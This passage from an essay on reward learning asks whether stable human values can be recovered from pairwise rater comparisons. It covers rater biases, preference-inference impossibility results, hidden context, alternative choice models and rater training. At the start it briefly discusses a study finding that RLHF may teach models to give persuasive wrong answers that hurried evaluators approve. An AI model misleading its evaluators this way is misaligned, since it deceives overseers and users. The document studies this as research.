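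Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They had enough compute to test only this setting, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen told them the reward models' limited information was deliberate and reflected how human evaluation works. I think the critics are right that this is a poor model of ordinary training, since a developer who wanted correct answers would let the model read the whole passage.

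The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it weakens the finding about the evaluators much less. People with the passage in front of them approved more than six in ten of the wrong persuasive answers in both reading settings, however those answers came about.

These approvals are errors by the evaluators' own standards. The evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had a financial reason to judge correctly. The answer key for those questions also came from people, who had read the passages without a time limit, so the study in effect compared hurried readers with unhurried ones. It didn't retest the hurried readers with more time, but few of them would probably have stood by an invented statistic.

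### Which answer comes second

Raters' choices respond to the order of the two answers, which is the plainest example of an influence that nobody would defend. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu describes, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and they cited differences they thought they had noticed.

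Raters of chatbot answers seem much less affected. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), on the dataset before HelpSteer3-Preference, reports a difference of 5.1% in favour of the second response. Raters may have remembered the second response better, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing each pair in both orders would settle this, because an answer's quality doesn't depend on its position. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), human raters saw 15 pairs and then the same pairs reversed.

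People don't always favour the same position. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports 1,618 answers to multiple-choice questions whose four options appeared in random order. People chose the first option 20.9% of the time, less than the 25% expected if position had no effect. These were quiz questions with right answers, so the result may not carry over to raters.

Randomising the order stops position from favouring any particular answer, but position bias still makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose raters prefer one answer 70% of the time but, in one comparison out of ten, take whichever answer comes second. With random order, the preferred answer wins 68% of the time. The reward model still scores it higher, but the score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.75.

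A rater's verdict on an answer can also depend on what else they see. In the study of job applicants described above, people valued 10 programs differently when they could compare them with 70. Something similar may happen with chatbot answers. In 45.5% of cases where two answers in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness score, raters asked to compare them still consistently preferred one. Seeing both answers may have improved the judgement by revealing a real difference that a five-point scale was too coarse to record. It may also have magnified a difference that would never matter to someone who reads only one answer, as most chatbot users do.

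To measure the effect of a third answer, we would have raters compare two answers alone and then again with a third one present. If a very long answer makes the medium one look concise, some raters will switch to the medium one, as the polite guest did with the slices when a larger one appeared. The guest could explain the switch and would stand by it. A rater might also give a good reason, such as not having realised how brief an answer could be, or might be embarrassed to learn that the third answer had made any difference.

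### Asking again with the cause in view

None of the experiments above had raters choose again after learning what had influenced their first choice. A few came close, and they show why such a test needs careful design.

Asking raters for their reasons isn't enough. The people who chose stockings gave reasons that had nothing to do with position, and Wu's raters justified choices they hadn't made. One rater chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" by the planet Venus. The researcher then presented the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as the rater's own choice, and the rater praised it for being specific and accurate. People who defend a choice they never made may also defend one they would give up if they knew what caused it, so the researcher has to tell raters the cause.

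But naming a cause can itself push people towards an answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a comparison in which three raters working alone chose answer A, as the original participant had. Three others chose B after reading AI-written comments that praised B's thoughtful conclusion and criticized A for ending with unexpected questions about a film. None of the raters could see the earlier conversation, in which the film might well have come up. If the raters who chose A had switched after reading the comments, we might have concluded that they had corrected a mistake, but the comments could just as easily have led them to make one.

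People may also keep a rating out of reluctance to change it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI system's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. They revised 17% of their ratings after seeing a correct assessment and 21% after seeing one with a planted error. The accuracy of the assessment seems to have made little difference to whether they changed their minds, so someone who keeps a choice after a second look hasn't necessarily reconsidered it.

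A sound test would need three groups of raters who had all picked the longer answer. We would tell the first group, truthfully, that the extra length was repetition, make an equally critical but irrelevant remark to the second, and say nothing to the third, then ask all three to choose again. Some raters in every group will switch, because people change some of their answers without prompting, as the kidney study showed. Suppose 40% switch after hearing about the repetition, 20% after the irrelevant remark and 10% after no remark. Then about 20 percentage points of the switching would be due to learning about the repetition, and those raters had probably mistaken length for substance.

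Raters might judge the same feature differently in different answers. A rater who picked a numbered list of steps for changing a tyre would probably keep that choice after we pointed out the numbering. If they had also picked a letter of condolence laid out in bullet points, they might want to reverse that choice. Both labels would show a preference for lists, but the rater would care about something closer to whether the format suited its reader.

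## Whether stable values can be recovered from comparisons

If a rater cares whether an answer's format suits its reader, a developer can infer this from the rater's labels only by using a choice model. A choice model is an assumption about how preferences produce choices, and it is needed because almost any value could otherwise explain any choice.

### Four accounts of Nora

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two parts, a reward function and a "planner". The reward function gives the worth of each action in each situation, and the planner turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, which depends on both parts.

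Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, they pick a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

Here are four accounts of Nora, who takes cake at parties and fruit at her desk:

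| What she values | How she chooses | What to serve her at a party |
|---|---|---|
| enjoyment, health and company | picks the snack that offers the most in total | cake |
| taking cake at parties and fruit at her desk | picks what she values most | cake |
| nothing | follows a fixed routine | anything |
| taking fruit at parties and cake at her desk | always picks what she values least | fruit |

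All four fit everything she has done and would still fit after a thousand more parties, but they imply different ways of treating her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, for any policy a system follows, there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so watching her can't rule that one out.

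When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The absurd accounts are very simple by this measure. Any account has to reproduce Nora's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour, and the "routine" account adds almost nothing to the description. The account on which she always picks what she values least is also simple, because we can take any sensible account, put a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner, and get the same behaviour from a program of nearly the same length.

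They also argue that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. Their reason is that a sensible account has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would need numbers for both. The conjecture could be false without rescuing Occam's razor, because the reversed account would still be about as short as the sensible one. (All of this supposes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character.)

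To recover stable values from comparisons, a developer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is making a mistake.

The Bradley–Terry formula makes one such assumption, that the option a person values more wins more often than not. This rules out the possibility that Nora always picks what she values least. But under this assumption, Joe's habit of taking whatever is at the front of the counter counts as a preference for prominent items. A developer can do better by specifying a particular error, such as giving too much weight to immediate benefits, and estimating its strength together with the values. A developer can also trust what people choose after they learn what influenced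 them. This needs an assumption too, because Nora's reply is also behaviour, and she might be trying to please whoever asked.

The proof shows that neither more data nor a better algorithm can remove the need for assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values. The search for values isn't hopeless, though, because some of these assumptions are reasonable. A developer is entitled to assume that Nora doesn't want the opposite of everything she takes, since nobody seriously believes that she does.

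### A score that follows the calendar

Suppose the Bradley–Terry assumption holds within each setting. Over many observations, Nora chooses cake over fruit 90% of the time at parties and 20% of the time at her desk. Cake's score minus fruit's is then ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 at parties and ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39 at her desk.

Now suppose the data don't record the setting. A model fitted to the pooled choices has one gap, which depends on where we happened to watch her:

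| Labels from parties | Cake's win rate | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 76% | 1.15 |

Nora's preferences are the same in every row, but the size and even the sign of the gap depend on the share of labels that come from parties. Fruit scores higher whenever that share is below three in seven. A gap of 0.20 makes her look nearly indifferent, although she has a clear preference in both places.

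A rater who imagines that a beginner asked a technical question may prefer a long explanation, while one who imagines an expert may prefer a short one. If the prompt doesn't reveal who asked, how much the comparisons favor one explanation over the other depends on how many raters imagined each kind of person.

### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It covers anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the date, the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. Anthropic's public dataset, for instance, mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the mixture isn't given the instruction the rater followed for each label.

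If raters compare every pair of options equally often, standard training provably ranks the options by Borda count. This measure from voting theory is, here, the average rate at which an option beats the others.

We can see why from how training works. If an option wins more often than the model predicts, training raises its score, and if it wins less often, training lowers it. The process settles when each option's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same field, so the scores must come out in the same order as the totals. (The limited-attention example, in which a clear but incomplete answer overtook the best one, worked the same way.)

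This can put the wrong option first. Suppose that 70% of a person's choices come from setting A and 30% from setting B, and that in each setting the person always takes the snack with the higher utility:

| | Utility in A | Utility in B | Average win rate | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fruit | 0.9 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Crisps | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Cake beats both rivals in setting A and loses to both in setting B, so it wins 70% of its comparisons. Fruit beats cake only in B, which is 30% of the time, but always beats crisps, so its average win rate is (0.30 + 1.00)/2, or 65%. Cake's best-fitting score is about 0.16 higher than fruit's. Yet an assistant ordering one snack without knowing the setting should order fruit, because it is nearly as good as cake in A and far better in B.

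The labels show that fruit lost to cake in A but not that it lost by only a tenth of a point. If fruit's utility in A were 0.1 instead of 0.9, every label would be the same, but fruit's average utility would fall to 0.37 and cake would be the right thing to order. No algorithm could distinguish these two people using only the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed method always recovers the ranking by average utility when context is hidden.

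This person's choices would tell us more about the strength of their preferences if they sometimes wavered. If they chose between close options almost at random, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, fruit would win nearly half of its comparisons with cake in A. With the utilities in the table as scores within each setting, fruit's average win rate would be 0.62 and cake's 0.54, so fruit would rank first. A developer who cleans up the data by removing people who waver may remove the only evidence of how strong the preferences are.

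Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every option and the noise's distribution meets a mild condition. A tired rater who is equally error-prone on every answer might fit this description, but a party doesn't, because it makes cake more attractive without changing the appeal of fruit.

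It is also unclear whether average utility is the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Ranking by win rate would remove this information and seriously harm the minority who need it, while ranking by average utility would keep it. But average utility also gives more influence to whoever feels most strongly, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous in other cases. It also requires a common scale for comparing different people's gains, and there is no agreed scale.

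When comparisons are combined by a voting rule, raters can change the result by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60 raters rank cake over fruit over crisps, and 40 rank fruit over cake over crisps. If everyone answers honestly, cake has an average win rate of 0.80 and fruit has 0.70. If the 40 pretend to prefer crisps to cake, cake falls to 0.60 and fruit comes first. Raters may not calculate like this, but they sometimes think about what a system will learn from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgements to teach a system the norms they wanted it to have.

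### Five kinds of extra information

Researchers have tried to supply what the labels lack in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption of its own:

| Remedy | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a range of scores | a warning that something is missing | the developer knows how to act on the warning |
| State the context | the setting of each choice | someone can tell which settings matter |
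| Change the choice model | a different link between values and choices | raters choose in the way the new model describes |
| Ask about features | the rater's reasons | raters know their reasons and mention all of them |
| Train the raters | labels that fit the choice model | training leaves the raters' values alone |

### A range of scores instead of one

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs an average and a spread, and the other outputs probabilities for a fixed set of scores. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a wide range, whereas a standard reward model would give it a middling score.

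They tested this on Anthropic's dataset. They also collected pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful:

| Training labels and method | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
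|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "cautious" model ranks answers by the low end of their range, the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below. A harmful answer that helps the user scores high on helpfulness but low on harmlessness, so the cautious model ranks it lower. The whole improvement came from this caution, and without it the model did slightly worse than one trained the standard way. The experiment didn't train a chatbot on these scores, so we don't know how much safer the chatbot would have been.

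The ranges did show that something was missing. In the version with an average and a spread, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the labels were all about helpfulness, and 77% when they were all about harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of label, the share fell to 53%. This figure gives a developer reason to look for a hidden cause but doesn't identify it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the affected answers.

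The method needs more than one pair of options. In the version with an average and a spread, cake's pooled win rate of 55% fixes only the ratio of the gap between the averages to their combined spread, at about 0.13. A small gap with a small spread fits this rate as well as a large gap with a large spread, so the model needs other comparisons to tell them apart.

Choosing by the low end of the range is also a policy that the developer adds. For the snacks in settings A and B, this policy results in fruit, because fruit's utility never drops below 0.9. The policy is sensible when a bad result would do serious harm, but it seems a little too cautious for a birthday, since the person would have liked cake slightly more.

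### Stating the context

The most direct remedy is to record the context of each comparison. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into two steps, first settling the context and then judging which answer is better in that context. It starts from Amartya Sen's distinction between judgements meant to hold in all circumstances and judgements that further information could reverse. Many comparison labels, perhaps most, are reversible. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it.

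They show that the total error is at most the sum of two parts: the system's error when given the true context, and the change in its prediction when it infers the wrong one. A system that predicts accurately in each context can therefore still be badly wrong if it misidentifies the context. For example, suppose Nora is at a party, where the true gap is 2.20. The system would predict 2.00 if given that context, but it infers that she is at her desk and predicts −1.30. The first part of the error is 0.20 and the second is 3.30, for a total of 3.50.

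To test whether models use a stated context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the preference between two answers reverses when the context changes. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A reader who wants nutritional and historical facts should prefer one essay, and a reader who wants the economic impact on the food industry should prefer the other. Because the contexts come in opposing pairs, a model that doesn't use them can do no better than chance.

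Existing models improved when given the context but sometimes didn't take full account of it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples outperformed both GPT-4 Turbo and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the datasets tested. Pitis and colleagues also report that 16 to 32 of a user's choices were enough to infer a profile that helped predict the rest. These results are encouraging, but the examples are artificial and, by design, rather easy to judge once the context is known.

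How much context to state is a harder question. Stating none gives us standard training. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred answer is the second one", which makes judging trivial but leaves the whole problem of finding that context. In between, a developer has to guess which circumstances matter. If we record "party" and "desk" but Nora cares about whether she has company, the model will fit both settings perfectly and still have no good prediction for a birthday she spends alone.

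### A different account of how people choose

Robots and software agents act over many steps, so raters may compare two clips of behaviour instead of two answers. The usual choice model assumes that raters prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that this assumption describes people poorly. In one of their examples, a car in the first clip speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second clip, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

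Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that the decisions in it fall less far short of the best possible ones. Where actions have certain outcomes,

regret = value at the start − (rewards during the clip + value at the end)

The "value" of a situation is the total reward still available to someone who acts as well as possible from there. With invented numbers, the first car starts in a safe position worth 10, earns nothing during the clip and ends in a position worth −50, so its regret is 10 − (0 − 50) = 60. The second starts in a dangerous position worth 9, loses 1 for the scrape and ends in a safe position worth 10, so its regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0.

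Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or summed rewards better predicts people's choices. They taught 50 people the costs and rewards in a simple game about a delivery van, then collected 1,812 comparisons from them. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average penalty for wrong predictions of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for a coin toss. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-perfect driving more often when there were few comparisons, but both models did well when there were many.

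What can be learned from the labels also depends on the choice model. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10, while the safe option pays nothing. On average, the gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who always prefers the larger reward will rank winning over safety and safety over losing in both cases, so the labels can't be used to tell whether the gamble was worth taking. (Fruit's utility couldn't be recovered in setting A for the same reason.) A rater who judges decisions will prefer the gamble to safety when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and safety to the gamble when the prize is 9, even if it wins. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels from raters who follow the regret model, a developer can always recover rewards that lead to the same best behaviour, a guarantee that doesn't hold for the summed-reward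 model.

But a rater needs to know how the environment works to recognise a good decision. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure to its right. A rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, so she prefers the clip in which it moves left. A system that uses the regret model and assumes she knows how the grid works will infer that she highly values the left edge.

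Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its rewards plus whatever the rater expects to follow, and learn the rewards and expectations separately. They prove that, under two assumptions, this recovers the rater's goals even when her beliefs are false. One assumption is that a single reward function expresses her preferences over all possible futures. The proof therefore assumes that the rater has stable values, which critics of preference purification doubt.

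The benefits for chatbots are limited so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training treats an answer as a single decision, which largely removes the differences between these choice models. They expect the differences to matter more for systems that act over many steps. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will still reward the wrong answer, whichever choice model is used.

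### Asking what mattered

A label for a choice between two mushrooms doesn't record whether colour or weight decided it. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore ask people which mushroom they prefer, which colour and size they prefer, and which features mattered to their choice.

The method also learns from what people leave out. If someone comparing two mushrooms mentions only colour and shape, the method infers that weight was irrelevant, swaps the mushrooms' weights, and adds the new pair to the training data with the same winner. If each item has eight features and a person mentions two, swapping the other six in every combination turns one comparison into 64. In experiments on mushroom foraging and flight booking, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than methods that used only part of this information. A user study found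 no significant increase in effort.

Multiplying the pairs also spreads mistakes. If one of the six features Nora didn't mention did matter, 32 of the 63 new pairs swap it, and some of their labels may be wrong. She might well forget to mention the candles, for example. People also sometimes explain choices they never made, as the raters in the switching experiment did, though they may find it easier to answer questions about one feature at a time than to give reasons.

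Peng and colleagues also assume that an item's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its features. The earlier table of enjoyment, health and company depends on the same assumption about Nora's snacks. The assumption fails for a rater who wants a list in one answer but not in another, because the list raises the first answer's reward and lowers the second's. A developer could replace the feature "is a list" with "suits the reader", but then someone has to judge whether each answer suits the reader.

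### Training raters to fit the formula

If people don't choose in the way the choice model assumes, a developer can change the model or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach in a version of the delivery game, aiming to change how participants expressed their preferences without changing their underlying goals.

In one experiment, three groups of about 40 people compared clips of the van. One group saw each clip's summed reward, another saw its regret, and the third saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but both groups that saw them chose significantly more in line with the model based on the number they were shown. A developer couldn't show these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires the rewards the developer is trying to learn.

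A second experiment didn't require this. The researchers taught ten people to judge by summed reward and ten by regret, and compared them with ten who were taught neither rule. Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than the untrained group did. The regret group's labels also produced better learned rewards, but the summed-reward group's labels did comparatively poorly, even though that group had followed its rule. Perhaps labels given by that rule leave out too much, as the gamble did. In any case, a close fit between raters and the choice model doesn't guarantee that a developer learns the right thing.

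Training also transferred unevenly. Participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a different game with a spaceship. Those trained on summed reward still followed their rule, but those trained on regret followed theirs no better than untrained people did, probably because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some rules and settings but not for others.

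In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had taught it to the participants, including how many points a coin was worth. Nobody can know the right answer for poems in this way. If a rater has no settled view of the goldfish poems, training her to judge them by a rule will make her labels more consistent, but the value that the developer then claims to have found may have come from the rule.

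Even so, I think the shift in attention is a good one. Much of the work up to 2024 took the labels as given and looked for better ways to process them. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine how raters produce the labels, and propose repeating questions, using response times, or redesigning the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from recent work that raters' judgements are better understood as survey answers than as observations of stable preferences. None of these papers shows that a developer can recover a rater's stable values from ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, but they make it easier to find out where the attempt goes wrong.

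### Health or green wrappers

Even when the context is stated and raters are attentive, a value and a surface feature may always appear together, as health and green wrappers did in Nora's snacks. Suppose she picks the healthy green snack over the unhealthy red one 90% of the time, and each snack's score is the sum of its features' weights. The weights on health and green must then add up to 2.20, but we can't tell from her choices how much of that total belongs to each.

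*Deep Value Benchmark* tests whether language models predict a user's choices from the user's values or from surface preferences. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who might repeatedly choose AI tools that avoid harm and adapt to the user over tools that correct past errors and never change. The model then predicts whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but never changes or one that corrects errors and adapts. Predicting the first follows the user's value, avoiding harm, rather than the surface preference for tools that adapt.

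Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value only 30% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 23% to 40%. Showing the models more examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the value raised the average to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate also varied with which value was tested, reaching 51% for tradition.

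These figures support only limited conclusions. The examples support both predictions equally, so a model that follows the surface preference hasn't made a logical error. According to the paper, predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and its human checks didn't test what people would predict from the choices alone. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are older than those now in use.

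Most importantly for comparison data, the researchers prompted finished chatbots and didn't train a reward model. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, in which values and surface features usually coincide in some cases but not others. The benchmark therefore shows a tendency that a reward model built from a chatbot might inherit, but not what it would learn from comparisons. The controlled pairs, in which reward models favoured padding that people mostly rejected, are better evidence that reward models risk learning surface features.

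A developer can reduce this risk by collecting comparisons in which the features don't appear together. Suppose Nora chooses between a healthy snack in a red wrapper and an unhealthy one in a green wrapper, and takes the healthy one 70% of the time. The weight on health must then exceed the weight on green by 0.85. Since the two weights add up to 2.20, the weight on health is about 1.52 and the weight on green is about 0.67.

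A few such comparisons tell us more than any number of comparisons with green apples could, but someone has to think of the wrapper first. Health could also be a proxy for something else. For example, Nora may want her colleagues to think she is disciplined, and she may eat quite differently at home.
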